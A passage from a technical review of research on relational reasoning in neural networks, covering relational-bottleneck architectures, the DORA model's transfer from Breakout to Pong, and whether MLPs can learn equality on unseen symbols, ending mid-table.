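*I*(*R*; *Y*) = *I*(*X*; *Y*)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The identity rules meet this condition. The comparisons for "p q p" are the same as those for "t u t", so a network that receives only comparisons cannot learn anything specific to p.

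A network can compare objects without having a bottleneck. In Raposo and colleagues' relation network, the shared function receives all the features of both objects and can pass any of them on, whereas a dot product between two embeddings reduces the pair to a single number.

Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, reduced the idea to its simplest form. Their Compositional Relational Network (CoRelNet) has no memory or controller. It puts the embeddings in the rows of a table *Z*, calculates

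*R* = softmax(*ZZ*ᵀ)

and gives *R* to an MLP. For the nine pictures of an identity-rules problem, the MLP receives 81 similarity scores and nothing else. CoRelNet did at least as well as the ESBN on new characters in the four tasks. Adding the embeddings to the MLP's input made generalisation worse, as one would expect if the network then learnt about particular characters.

They also used a set of tasks called Relational Games, in which each picture has objects on a three-by-three grid. The networks trained for 2,500 steps on one family of shapes, pentominoes, and the test used another, hexominoes:

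| Task | CoRelNet | ESBN | PrediNet | Transformer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the objects the same? | 94.7% | 60.9% | 99.1% | 96.3% | 50% |
| Do two rows have the same pattern? | 97.7% | 81.1% | 50.3% | 50.3% | 50% |
| Do colour and shape each match? | 47.2% | 31.2% | 74.9% | 89.1% | 25% |
| Is the darker object on the left? | 99.2% | 49.9% | 94.9% | 96.0% | 50% |

The second task is the closest to a one-example test, because the network must check whether the last row follows the pattern of the first, such as AAB. Networks with a bottleneck did far better than the others on this task, but far worse when the answer depended on colour and shape separately, probably because one similarity score per pair cannot show whether the colour or the shape matched.

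### Symbols in place of features

Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, built a bottleneck into a transformer. Ordinary self-attention calculates

*X*′ = softmax(*φ*_q(*X*) *φ*_k(*X*)ᵀ) *φ*_v(*X*)

The functions *φ*_q and *φ*_k produce the query and key vectors. What each position takes from the others is *φ*_v(*X*), the values, which contain the objects' features. The output therefore mixes relations with features. The Abstractor replaces the values:

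*A* = *σ*(*φ*_q(*X*) *φ*_k(*X*)ᵀ) *S*

Here *σ* is a softmax or a similar function, and *S* is a list of learned vectors called symbols. In the simplest version, each position has one symbol, which doesn't depend on the input. If the network has learnt to compare identity, the third position takes mostly the symbols for positions one and three in both "p q p" and "t u t", so the outputs match.

(The names differ from the ESBN's. What the ESBN retrieves from memory is called a key, whereas what a transformer retrieves is called a value.)

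Because *φ*_q and *φ*_k can differ, the Abstractor can also learn relations with a direction, such as "comes before". Altabaa and colleagues gave 64 lists of random numbers a fixed order and trained networks on half of the 4,096 possible pairs. The Abstractor learnt to order pairs it had not been trained on, but CoRelNet could not learn the task at all, because it gives *x* and *y* the same score in either order. A version of CoRelNet with two different learned projections succeeded.

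The Abstractor also needed far fewer examples than a standard transformer to learn to sort sequences of ten objects. When Altabaa and colleagues restored ordinary attention values but left the rest of the network unchanged, most of this advantage disappeared. Practising first on 3,000 problems with a partly different order helped the Abstractor learn the main sorting task faster, but did not help the transformer. These tests reused the training objects, so they measure how quickly a network learns a relation, not whether it can apply the relation to unseen symbols.

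Most practical tasks require features as well as relations. For school-style mathematics problems, Altabaa and colleagues therefore connected the output stage to both an Abstractor and an ordinary transformer encoder. With two million training examples per problem type, this network did better than transformers of similar size on all five types. The best version selected its symbols partly based on the objects' features, which weakens the bottleneck.

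The Dual Attention Transformer, a successor to the Abstractor, keeps ordinary attention and adds a relational kind. Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, explain that the Abstractor uses the same scores to direct attention and to represent the relation, while the new design calculates a separate set for each. The benefit for ordinary language has been small. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the design lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 16.94 to 16.09 in a model with 350 million weights, and that larger models gained less.

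### Finding the objects first

The ESBN and CoRelNet received each character in its own picture, which removed the difficulty that Kim and colleagues had found in convolutional networks. Both models also depended on clean pictures. *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction* (Webb, Mondal and Cohen, 2023) cites experiments by Mohit Vaishnav and Thomas Serre in which small shifts in position or random noise made the ESBN much less accurate.

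Their own network, OCRA, receives all the characters in one picture and separates them with a method called slot attention. A fixed number of "slots", each a list of numbers, compete to account for the parts of the picture, until each slot represents roughly one object. The researchers first trained this stage to reconstruct pictures of several objects, leaving out the characters in the later test. OCRA then compares each pair of slots *k* and *l* by calculating

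*r*ₖₗ = (*z*ₖ*W*_z · *z*ₗ*W*_z) *W*_r + *m*ₖ*W*_m + *m*ₗ*W*_m

where *z* is an object's features, *m* is its position and each *W* is a table of learned weights. The first term is the bottleneck, since it depends on the features only through one dot product. The other terms record where the two objects are. A transformer then processes the results for all the pairs.

*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) keeps the slots but replaces the dot products and the transformer with look-up tables. Its network, SLOT-DWN, sorts the objects into reading order and converts each one into a string of bits by comparing its features with a series of thresholds. For every pair of objects, one table takes the first bit of each object, another takes the second bit of each, and so on. A table has four entries, for the inputs 00, 01,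 10 and 11. Training determines the entries, so a table can learn to output 1 when the bits match. Further layers of tables combine the results, and the number of 1s in the final layer gives the score for an answer.

With five characters in training and the other 95 in the test, the results were:

| Network | Same-different | Match-to-sample | Distribution-of-three | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
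| ResNet-50, without slots | 67% | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Slots and a relation network | 77% | 62% | 52% | 66% |
| Slots and a transformer | 68% | 74% | 61% | 78% |
| OCRA | 88% | 85% | 86% | 93% |
| SLOT-DWN | 99% | 88% | 84% | 91% |

Separating the objects was therefore not enough without a bottleneck. When same-different training used only two characters, SLOT-DWN fell to 85% and OCRA to 66%.

SLOT-DWN was also less accurate on unseen shapes in a harder set of puzzles, similar to Raven's matrices. Eren and colleagues trained it on simple geometric shapes and tested it on others, such as stars and card suits. With one rule per puzzle, its accuracy was 94% on the training shapes and 84% on the new ones. With three rules, it was 80% and 70%. OCRA and a version of the Abstractor with slots were more accurate on both kinds of shape, but their accuracy also fell on the new ones.

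Part of the problem seems to be how the network encodes the objects, since a bottleneck can pass on a relation only if the encoding before it preserves that relation. Eren and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify from the bit strings which property a rule concerned. On new shapes, the classifiers were right 98% of the time for rules about shade, but only 45% for rules about shape.

### Is the relation built in?

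One objection is that these networks generalise sameness because their designers built it in. Weyde and Kopparti had already shown that a network with built-in comparisons can recognise identity rules in new letters. A dot product is more general than their comparisons but serves much the same purpose. If two embeddings have the same magnitude, their dot product is highest when they are identical, even for an object the network has never encountered.

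Experiments by Kerg and colleagues support the objection. The ESBN and CoRelNet still did well on the four basic tasks when the encoder was left at its random starting weights. Webb and colleagues had found the same for the ESBN, whereas a transformer with a random encoder scored 28% on the identity rules with five training characters. The encoder only needs to give different characters different embeddings, which the dot product then compares.

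Kerg and colleagues then replaced the dot product with a learned version,

(*W*₁*z*ᵢ) · (*W*₂*z*ⱼ)

Training could have restored the original comparison by making *W*₁ and *W*₂ equal, but it did not, and the networks generalised poorly. SLOT-DWN's accuracy on match-to-sample similarly fell from 88% to 66% when Eren and colleagues let training decide which bits each table should compare. In both cases, the designers could build in a comparison that gradient descent failed to learn from a few characters.

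The network still has the nontrivial task of learning which pattern of matches leads to which answer. Kerg and colleagues trained CoRelNet on four-place patterns with at most two different characters, such as ABAA, and tested it on patterns with exactly three, made from new characters. It was nearly perfect. It did much worse when they removed both ABAA and ABAB from the training set, although removing either one alone did no harm.

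The built-in comparison can also be wrong for the task. In another experiment, each character had a coloured background that the network had to ignore. A random encoder no longer worked, because two copies of a character on different backgrounds had different embeddings. Even a trained encoder often needed strong regularisation, an extra penalty for using many features. A later section describes a bottlenecked MLP that failed on a task about lines.

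Webb, Frankland and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture contains a bias towards relations, and argue that such a bias could explain how people learn abstract concepts from so little experience. Young children typically learn relational tasks from fewer than about 20 examples, while standard networks need thousands. Large language models can solve analogies without a built-in bottleneck, but only after training on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. The results with untrained ducklings give this argument some support.

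This is a reasonable defence of the design, but the comparison with children is too generous to the ESBN. Webb, Frankland and colleagues write that it can learn relational patterns from as few as four examples. That figure comes from the same-different task, which normalisation and the dot product almost solve by themselves. For the identity rules, the smallest training set had 8,640 problems, and the network went through it 50 times, whereas Marcus's infants heard 48 strings. The ESBN learned the identity rules from very few characters, but nobody has shown that it can learn them from very few problems.

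A bottleneck may also improve what the rest of the network learns. Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, trained two feedforward networks to judge how similar two shapes were in size and brightness. One calculated the distance between the two embeddings, and the other passed them to an MLP. The network with the distance calculation learnt faster, did better on sizes and brightnesses outside the training range, and came to represent size and brightness separately, although those two dimensions were not built into the architecture. But the task was to judge similarity, so the distance calculation was already very close to the required answer.

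More varied training can sometimes replace the built-in separation. Webb and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which a Neural Turing Machine applied what it had learnt to new fillers, each a list of 50 random numbers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training fillers covered the range so densely that new ones were close to familiar ones. If so, the network may have been interpolating, as Geiger and colleagues' LSTM may have been with its two-number symbols. Pretrained language models are a stronger example of training replacing the separation, because some of their attention heads work much like an Abstractor although nobody designed them to.

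## From Breakout to Pong: transfer between two video games

In networks with a relational bottleneck, the designers supply the comparison between objects. DORA (Discovery of Relations by Analogy), a 2008 model, has to build relations such as "to the right of" from examples. A later version learnt the video game Breakout and then played Pong without practice.

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle left and right along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at bricks above. In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen, trying to hit the ball past an opponent's paddle.

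The single prior example here is a whole task, Breakout, which DORA practised for more than a thousand games. *Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning* (Doumas, Puebla and Martin, 2018) called the result one-shot generalisation. The fullest account, *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization* (Doumas, Puebla and colleagues, 2022), uses "zero-shot" for the same kind of test because DORA had no training on Pong.

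### Training and scores

In *Relation learning in a neurocomputational architecture supports cross-domain transfer*, Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2019) compared DORA with four deep networks. Two were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which learn from points scored to estimate the value of each possible move. The third was a graph network, which treats each object as a node and passes information between nodes. The fourth learnt from the correct move for each screen, which was the move that kept the paddle level with the ball. The researchers also tested two people who were new to both games.

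| Player | Input | Games of Breakout | First games of Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Each object's position, size and colour | 1,250 | Good |
| DQN | The last four screens | 31,003 | Poor |
| DQN with DORA's visual front end | As for DORA | 20,739 | Poor |
| Graph network | Each object's position, area, colour and velocity | 10,000 | Poor |
| Network taught the correct moves | Positions of the ball and paddles in four screens | 4,002 | Poor |
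| Two people | The screen | 300 each | Good |

The networks and the two people all played Breakout well by the end of training, and the networks matched or beat the people. DORA needed far fewer games than the other networks. *Predicate learning via neural oscillations supports one-shot generalization between video games* (Doumas, Puebla and colleagues, 2019) puts the DQN's training at 10 million games, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

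The papers give the scores as bar charts, without exact figures. In the 2018 paper, a Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so zero is a tie. The Pong chart in the conference paper runs from about −20 to 10. DORA did well in its first game and stayed at that level over 100 games.

The human comparison is limited because it is based on only two people. The 2022 paper adds a small study in which people played one game for 50 minutes and the other for 10. It found transfer in both directions.

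### How DORA builds a relation

DORA starts with a list of features for each object, including its position and size. The values are absolute, so the list doesn't include relations such as the ball being to the right of the paddle. DORA derives relations from these values in three stages.

The first is to find which of two values is larger. DORA codes a larger value with more active units, so the comparison depends on the sign of

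*E* = Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the activities of the units that code the two values. If the ball is 12 steps from the left edge and the paddle is 9, *E* is 3. If they are at 60 and 20, *E* is 40. The sign is positive both times. Weyde and Kopparti's comparison units discarded the sign, so they could detect sameness but not direction.

DORA obtains the sign through competition between two units, one for the ball's position and one for the paddle's, which inhibit each other. If the ball's unit has more input, it fires first, and a small circuit attaches a "more" feature to it. An inhibitor then silences it, the paddle's unit fires, and the circuit attaches a "less" feature to that unit. If the two values are equal, both units fire together and receive a "same" feature.

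In the second stage, DORA compares two objects from different screens. Suppose that the ball was the object further right in one screen and the paddle was further right in another. When DORA activates both, the features they share ("more" and "horizontal position") receive about twice as much input as those they don't, such as colour. A new unit then forms connections to all the active features:

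Δ*w*ⱼ = *γ* *a* (*a*ⱼ − *w*ⱼ)

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight to feature *j*, *a*ⱼ is the activity of that feature, *a* is the activity of the new unit and *γ* sets the speed of learning. Each weight moves towards the activity of its feature, so the shared features end up with about twice the weight of the others. Further comparisons weaken the weights to features found in only a few examples. This leaves a predicate, a representation of a property (here, "further right than something") that DORA can apply to any object.

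The last stage links predicates that regularly occur together. Whenever one object is further right, another is further left, so DORA joins the two predicates into a single relation, "right of (ball, paddle)".

DORA does not require feedback to learn relations. It made random moves for its first 250 games of Breakout, then ran 2,500 learning trials on the resulting screens. It learned 17 relations, including "above", "wider" and "same colour".

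### Binding by the timing of firing

If the units for "further right", "further left", "ball" and "paddle" are all active at once, they do not indicate which object is on the right. A network needs some way to bind each object to its role. The ESBN did this with an external memory, whereas DORA uses the order in which units fire:

- for "the ball is right of the paddle": further right, ball, further left, paddle
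- for "the paddle is right of the ball": further right, paddle, further left, ball.

DORA uses the same four units for both objects, so what it has learnt about "further right" applies to either one. Units fire in order without a central clock because they inhibit one another and each has an inhibitor that turns it off after a while, letting the next one fire.

Doumas and colleagues tested whether the timing mattered by cutting the inhibition between units to a tenth of its usual strength. When they did this from the start, DORA learnt no useful predicates, still played Breakout poorly after 20,000 games and could not play Pong. When they did it only after DORA had learnt Breakout, it again failed to transfer to Pong. DORA therefore depends on timing. The researchers accept that another network might bind objects to roles differently, and argue only that the binding signal must be independent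 of what the units represent.

### From "move right" to "move up"

DORA learnt which moves to make by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the value of each move in each situation and updates it after every move. Each situation consisted of the ball's position relative to the paddle and relative to the ball's own previous position. After 1,000 games, the table amounted to a set of rules, such as moving right if the paddle is left of the ball.

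The move is itself a relation, because a paddle that has moved right is further right than it was before. In DORA's terms, with "more-x" for "further right", the rule is

more-x (ball, paddle) → more-x (paddle after, paddle before)

DORA converts this into a rule for Pong in four steps:

1. It samples the moves available in Pong and describes them with relations it already has. With "more-y" for "higher", moving up is more-y (paddle after, paddle before).
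2. This description retrieves the Breakout rule from memory, because both contain "more" and a paddle that changes position.
3. DORA maps the two moves onto each other, so more-x corresponds to more-y and the paddle in Breakout corresponds to the paddle in Pong.
4. The first half of the Breakout rule, about the ball, has no counterpart yet in Pong. DORA recruits new units to fill the gap, copying the ball across and using more-y in place of more-x.

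The result is

more-y (ball, paddle) → more-y (paddle after, paddle before)

In Pong, the transferred rule is to move the paddle up when it is below the ball. The rules for moving down and staying still transfer the same way.

This transfer is quite easy to get right. If DORA had mapped "further right" onto "lower" instead of "higher", the new rule would have been "if the ball is lower, move down", which is also correct. Any mapping works as long as it makes the same substitution in both halves of the rule, because the rule in both games is to move towards the ball.

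### What the researchers supplied

DORA gets its objects from a visual front end instead of learning to see them. The front end finds edges, treats anything inside a closed edge as one object, and measures the object's position, size and colour. Doumas and colleagues call this a vast oversimplification of human vision, but adequate for studying learning and transfer. Their conference paper reports that a pretrained object detector worked just as well, which shows that the method of finding objects matters little. But DORA still received the objects ready-made, which had also greatly helped Kim and colleagues' convolutional networks.

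The circuit for "more", "less" and "same" also depends heavily on design choices. The connections to the features that come to mean "more" start out random, so in that sense DORA learns them. But the circuit has detectors tuned to early, late and simultaneous firing, and the researchers chose its settings so that it would follow the sign of *E*. It would also assign "more" and "less" to properties that have no magnitude, so another mechanism must determine when to use it. In the 2018 paper, Doumas and colleagues acknowledge that the system needs a built-in ability to compare separate streams of information and to respond to timing, but they maintain that it needs no relations in advance.

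A bigger concession is that the researchers specified which of the 17 relations DORA had learnt mattered for Breakout. With three possible relations between ball and paddle, three for the ball's movement and three moves, the table needed only about 27 entries. Comparing the ball and paddle on all five measures of position and size would allow 3⁵ = 243 combinations, before taking movement into account. Doumas and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption and say that a full account would have to solve the problem of selecting relations.

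Puebla and Doumas (2022) took up that problem in *Learning Rules from Rewards* with a different model, the Relational Regression Tree Learner, which selects relevant relations while it learns to play. They tested it on three Atari games. Its rules refer to specific objects and have no variables that could stand for any object.

### Whether the comparison was fair

Doumas and colleagues anticipated the objection that DORA succeeded only because it had better input. Three of the four deep networks used the same visual front end as DORA and still failed at Pong, so the front end alone cannot explain DORA's success.

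But unlike DORA, the networks had no circuit for "more" and "less", no list of relevant relations and no step that maps one game's moves onto another's. For example, the network taught the correct moves was trained on Breakout, where the right move depends only on the horizontal positions of the ball and paddle, while in Pong it depends only on the vertical ones. Even a network that could always tell when the ball was right of the paddle would fail at Pong unless something connected the horizontal relation to the vertical one, and nothing in its training did.

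The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training on Breakout does not teach a network to play Pong, but it does not separate the effect of DORA's relations from the effect of its mapping. A useful control would have been a deep network that received DORA's relations as input, with and without help in matching the two games' moves.

A further test also made an uneven comparison. The researchers trained the deep networks on Pong until they were competent and then returned them to Breakout, which they could no longer play. DORA could still play Breakout with no significant drop in its score, but it had done no further training on Pong, so it had much less opportunity to forget.

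### How far two games can show

Breakout and Pong look different, but moving the paddle towards the ball works in both. DORA's rules don't involve the bricks or the opponent. If the second game had required the player to dodge the ball, the same mapping would still have sent the paddle towards it. Doumas and colleagues concede that DORA's abilities fall far short of people's, which extend well beyond playing a few video games.

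The evidence for broader transfer comes from other experiments. DORA also transferred from Pong to Breakout. Another version learnt its relations from 300 pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes instead of game screens. It then needed only 800 games to learn Breakout, and again transferred to Pong. This is good evidence that the relations were not tied to one game.

They also gave DORA analogies in which matching objects by appearance gave the wrong answer. If a square is above a circle in one pair and a circle is above a square in the other, the two upper objects correspond, although they look different. DORA matched the objects by role in all 100 trials. In the 2019 preprint, Doumas and colleagues used objects whose features DORA had never encountered, which makes them unseen symbols in a strict sense, and it still mapped them correctly. However, the researchers had already expressed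 each pair as a relation DORA knew, so the test showed that DORA could map the objects but did not test whether it could recognise the relation.

There appears to be no independent replication of the Breakout-Pong result, or direct comparison between DORA and newer game-playing agents. A wider test of transfer could use the variations that Atari's designers built into games such as Breakout and Space Invaders. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) used them to study transfer in deep networks. The variations change several aspects of a game, separately and in combination, so they could show which changes a set of learnt relations still holds after.

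## Can a plain feedforward network learn equality?

DORA, the ESBN and similar designs have built-in comparisons because their designers doubted that ordinary networks could learn relations unaided. The MLP, which has no built-in comparisons, is the hardest test of that doubt. In 2023, a mathematical proof seemed to show that MLPs could not learn such relations. A year later, an MLP learnt one of the tasks that the proof had apparently ruled out. Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because the two networks received the symbols in different ways.

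### Template tasks

The proof is by Boix-Adserà and colleagues, who first needed an exact definition of a relational task. A template task is a set of templates, each with a label. To make a training item, one picks a template at random, replaces its wildcards with random tokens and attaches the label. The same-different task has two templates:

αα → +1

αβ → −1

After training only on pairs of A and B, a network generalises to unseen symbols if it gives about +1 for CC and −1 for CD.

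Telling ABA from ABB is also a template task, with the templates αβα and αββ. Templates can contain fixed tokens too, as in this pair of short programs:

α = 1; β = −1; print(α) → +1

α = 1; β = −1; print(β) → −1

The variable names are arbitrary, so a network that has learnt the task should give the right label whatever they are.

In all these cases the network outputs a number, so it never has to produce an unseen symbol, which was half of the problem for the recurrent network in the 1999 infant study. If an MLP fails here, the cause must be how it handles its input.

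### Why an MLP with one-hot inputs fails

In the proof, each token has a one-hot code, and the network's input is the codes for successive positions joined end to end. Four tokens and two positions therefore give eight input units. The sequence CC activates the C units for the first and second positions (C₁ and C₂), while CD activates C₁ and D₂.

If training uses only A and B, the weights from the units for C and D keep their random starting values, as in the 1999 network. Nothing in those weights connects C₂ with C₁ any more than it connects D₂ with C₁. The proof turns this into an exact argument:

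1. Train an ordinary MLP on A and B.
2. Train a second MLP from the same starting weights, but with the inputs C₂ and D₂ swapped. No training item uses either unit, so every update is the same and both networks end up with the same weights.
3. The starting weights from C₂ and D₂ come from the same random distribution, so swapping them leaves the distribution unchanged. Over many training runs, the swapped networks are therefore statistically identical to ordinary ones.
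4. The swap turns CC into CD. Over many runs, the outputs for CC must therefore have the same distribution as the outputs for CD.

The average output is the same for both strings, so it cannot be close to both +1 and −1. For at least one of them, the expected squared error is at least

¼ (1 − (−1))² = 1

which is no better than always answering 0. Accuracy fares no better. If 70% of trained networks call CC "same", then 70% also call CD "same", and the average over the two strings is 50%. Weyde and Kopparti's MLP, which also had one-hot inputs, scored exactly that on new letters.

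The proof has six premises:

- The one-hot codes go straight into the first fully connected layer.
- The starting weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution.
- Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each random item or small batch, or a close relative such as Adam.
- The templates consist only of wildcards. Otherwise, a fixed token might reveal the label.
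- At least two templates have different labels.
- There are at least as many unseen tokens as positions in the string, so unseen tokens alone can fill any template.

The number of layers, the amount of training data and the length of training make no difference. A large enough MLP can approximate any continuous function, so weights that solve the task exist, but training does not reliably find them. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also prove that transformers can succeed on these tasks with enough varied data (see the next section).

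### MLPs against transformers on three geometric tasks

In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) compared MLPs with small transformers on three tasks adapted from psychology, using points on a plane as inputs. Each network trained on a stream of new examples, up to about a million in all, and they compared the networks by the total computation training required. They also tested a network with a relational bottleneck, which received only dot products between points.

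In match-to-sample, five points are evenly spaced around a circle, and the network must identify which is nearest to a sixth. In sphere oddball, five points form a loose cluster, and the network must identify the sixth, which is some distance away. In line oddball, five points are on a line through the origin, and the sixth is off the line.

| Task | Computation needed | Performance under new conditions |
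|---|---|---|
| Match-to-sample | Least for the bottlenecked network, then the MLP, then the transformer | With circles of other sizes, the MLP and the bottlenecked network did well and the transformer soon failed |
| Sphere oddball | The same order, with a wide gap between MLP and transformer | With the oddball further away, the MLP and the bottlenecked network stayed perfect and the transformer got worse |
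| Line oddball | Slightly less for the MLP than for the transformer; the simplest bottlenecked network never learnt the task | The MLP beat the transformer at almost all distances |

In match-to-sample, the five points came in clockwise order during training. When Tong and Pehlevan presented them in random order, no network generalised well, not even the one that received only dot products, which could have solved the task in any order by choosing the largest of its five inputs.

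The regular spacing probably explains why it did not learn to do this. If the sixth point is at an angle *φ* from the first, the dot products are proportional to

cos *φ*, cos(*φ* − 72°), cos(*φ* − 144°), and so on.

Any two neighbouring values in this list determine the rest, so the network can find the nearest point without comparing all five. Random order removes this pattern. The networks had therefore learnt a shortcut that depended on the arrangement of the points, and a bottleneck did not prevent it.

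The bottlenecked network's failure on line oddball has a different cause. It had no hidden layers, so each of its answers was a fixed weighted sum of the dot products. That works for sphere oddball, where a point's dot product with itself, measured from the centre of the group, gives its squared distance from the centre. For points *i* and *j* on a line through the centre, however, the dot products satisfy

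*R*ᵢⱼ² = *R*ᵢᵢ *R*ⱼⱼ

and a weighted sum cannot check a relation between products. With two hidden layers added, the network solved the task at little extra cost. The dot products had contained the necessary information all along, so this failure is evidence against a very shallow network more than against bottlenecks.

These tasks favour MLPs in some ways, because the inputs are short and a million examples densely cover a small region of the plane. Tong and Pehlevan also tested the networks on in-context regression, where each input contains several points that follow a new linear rule, plus one whose value the network must predict. MLPs did about as well as transformers when given eight example points and enough computation. They failed to learn from context at all with more than 26 example points, but a one-example relational test is well below that limit.

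### The premise that the counterexample drops

The geometric tasks do not contradict the proof, because their inputs are coordinates rather than one-hot codes. Tong and Pehlevan therefore also tried the same-different task. They passed the one-hot codes through an embedding matrix, an initially random table that converts each token into a list of numbers, then fed the two lists to an MLP with four hidden layers.

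The network was trained on 1.28 million pairs made from half of the symbols and tested on the other half. Accuracy was well above chance once there were more than about 512 symbols in total, and nearly perfect beyond about 4,096, with 2,048 of them used in training.

The proof fails here because it relies on swapping C and D in the second position alone, which turns CC into CD. That swap is possible when one-hot codes go straight into the first layer, because C₂ and D₂ have their own weights. In the counterexample, both positions use the same embedding matrix, so each letter has the same vector in both, and swapping C and D changes both positions. CC becomes DD and CD becomes DC, so the labels stay the same. The counterexample therefore drops the proof's first premise, that one-hot codes enter the fully connected layer directly.

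Tong and Pehlevan relate their result to Geiger and colleagues' experiments with random number lists. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) likewise attributes success on such tasks to distributed representations. But a distributed code must also be the same in every position, so that CC is one list repeated. If each position had its own random embedding matrix, C's list in the first position would be unrelated to its list in the second, and the proof would apply again.

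The embeddings do not need to be learnt. Even when they are, the entries for an unseen token stay practically at their random starting values, because no training item uses them. The same researchers later showed that a fixed random table also works.

Tong and Pehlevan call direct one-hot input "pathological" and point out that Boix-Adserà and colleagues gave embeddings to their transformers but not to their MLPs. The criticism is fair if the aim is to compare the architectures as people normally use them. But a shared embedding gives the MLP part of the answer, since it guarantees that a symbol has the same representation wherever it appears. It gives much less than the ESBN's dot product, because the MLP still has to learn to compare the two lists. Li and Webb found that an MLP with token embeddings can also complete ABA and ABB, though it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer.

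### Why many symbols help

Tong and Pehlevan prove that a network will generalise if its output and the correct label both change smoothly with the input, it fits the training items closely, and every new input is very close to a training item. In the worst case, the last condition requires a number of training items that grows exponentially with the length of the input.

This guarantee is about interpolation, and it does not explain the same-different result very well. Exact equality is not smooth, because the label changes as soon as one of two identical symbols is altered at all. Random lists of many numbers are also far apart, so a few thousand training symbols cannot include one close to every new symbol. The MLP must have learnt something that also holds for symbols far from any in training.

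*When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (Guan and Bradic, 2026) shows that, for classifiers that train only their last layer, the number of symbols is only a rough measure of data diversity. Two training sets can use each token equally often and have the same number of overlaps between items, yet lead to different results, because it also matters which items overlap. In the same-different task with 100 tokens, two random "same" pairs share a token 1% of the time, a "same" and a "different" pair 2%, and two "different" pairs about 4%. These accidental overlaps can pull a classifier away from the rule.

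The guarantee does not extend to an MLP with one-hot inputs. When only its last layer is trained, the network treats two strings as similar only if they have the same token in the same position. CC shares no tokens with AA or AB, so the network treats it as equally similar to both.

### A solution with four hidden units

In the same-different test, the MLP needed about 2,000 training symbols. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, found that an MLP can learn the task from about five symbols.

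They began by writing down a solution by hand. Each symbol is a list of *d* random numbers, and the network receives two lists, *z* and *z*′. It has four hidden units, which again turn negative values into zero. Let *s* be the sum of the numbers in *z*, and *t* the sum of those in *z*′. The four units receive

*s* + *t*, −*s* − *t*, *s* − *t* and −*s* + *t*

In the first two units, the weights for the two symbols are parallel, meaning that they point in the same direction. In the other two they are antiparallel, or exactly opposite. Each couple of units produces an absolute value, as in Geiger and colleagues' hand-made network. With an output weight of 1 for the parallel units and −*ρ* for the antiparallel ones, the result is

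*f* = |*s* + *t*| − *ρ* |*s* − *t*|

and the network answers "same" if *f* is positive.

If the symbols are identical, *s* equals *t*, so the second term is zero and *f* is 2|*s*|, which is positive. The network is therefore right about every "same" pair. If the symbols differ, the network's answer depends on *ρ*. Suppose *s* is 0.7 and *t* is 0.3. With *ρ* = 1, *f* is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the network wrongly answers "same". With *ρ* = 10, *f* is 1.0 − 4.0 = −3.0, and it correctly answers "different".

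For random symbols, *s* + *t* and *s* − *t* are independent and have the same distribution, so the probability of getting a "different" pair right is

(2/*π*) arctan *ρ*

This is 50% for *ρ* = 1, 94% for *ρ* = 10 and over 99% for *ρ* = 100. The remaining errors occur on pairs of different symbols whose sums are almost equal. Geiger and colleagues' version compared the symbols number by number, which is stricter but needs more units.

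### Rich and lazy training

Whether gradient descent finds weights of this kind depends on how much the hidden layer changes during training. In rich training, the hidden units change substantially and come to represent something useful for the task. In lazy training, they stay almost as they were at the random start, and the network fits the data through tiny changes. Tong and Pehlevan controlled this with a number *γ* in the formula for the network's output:

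*f*(*x*) = (1 / (*γ*√*d*)) Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *φ*(*w*ᵢ · *x*)

Here *w*ᵢ contains the weights into hidden unit *i*, *a*ᵢ is its output weight and *φ* sets negative values to zero. When *γ* is very small, the formula multiplies the sum by a very large number, so the network can fit the training items with much smaller weight changes than it needs when *γ* is 1. The researchers also multiplied the learning rate by *γ*², which keeps the output changing at roughly the same speed for different values of *γ*.

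A simplified case shows why rich training leads to parallel and antiparallel weights. Suppose that each hidden unit squares its input, and let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be its weights for the first and second symbols. The unit's average output for a "same" pair is |*v*₁ + *v*₂|²/*d*, and for a "different" pair it is (|*v*₁|² + |*v*₂|²)/*d*. The difference is

2 *v*₁ · *v*₂ / *d*

A unit with a positive output weight separates the two classes best when this difference is largest. For weights of fixed total size, this happens when *v*₁ = *v*₂, while the best choice for a unit with a negative output weight is *v*₁ = −*v*₂. Tong and Pehlevan prove this for unlimited training symbols and fixed output weights. For ordinary hidden units they rely on an approximate argument, which their simulations support. The weights became almost perfectly parallel or antiparallel in rich training and showed no clear structure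 in lazy training.

### How many symbols each kind of training needs

The approximate argument also predicts how accurate a rich network will be on unseen symbols after training on *L* symbols. The network gets all "same" pairs right, as in the four-unit solution, so only "different" pairs can cause errors. On such a pair, the parallel and antiparallel units each contribute a sum of about *L*(*L* − 1) independent random terms. Both sums have the same average size, but the output weights multiply the antiparallel one by *ρ*. With more terms, random variation matters less and the larger weight decides the answer more reliably. The predicted accuracy is

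½ + ½ Φ( √( 2(*L*² − *L*) / (13(*π* − 2)) ) )

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. For *L* = 3, the square root is √(12/14.84) = 0.90. Φ(0.90) is about 0.82, so the accuracy is 0.5 + 0.41, or 91%. The formula applies only from three symbols upwards:

| Training symbols | Square root | "Different" pairs right | Overall accuracy |
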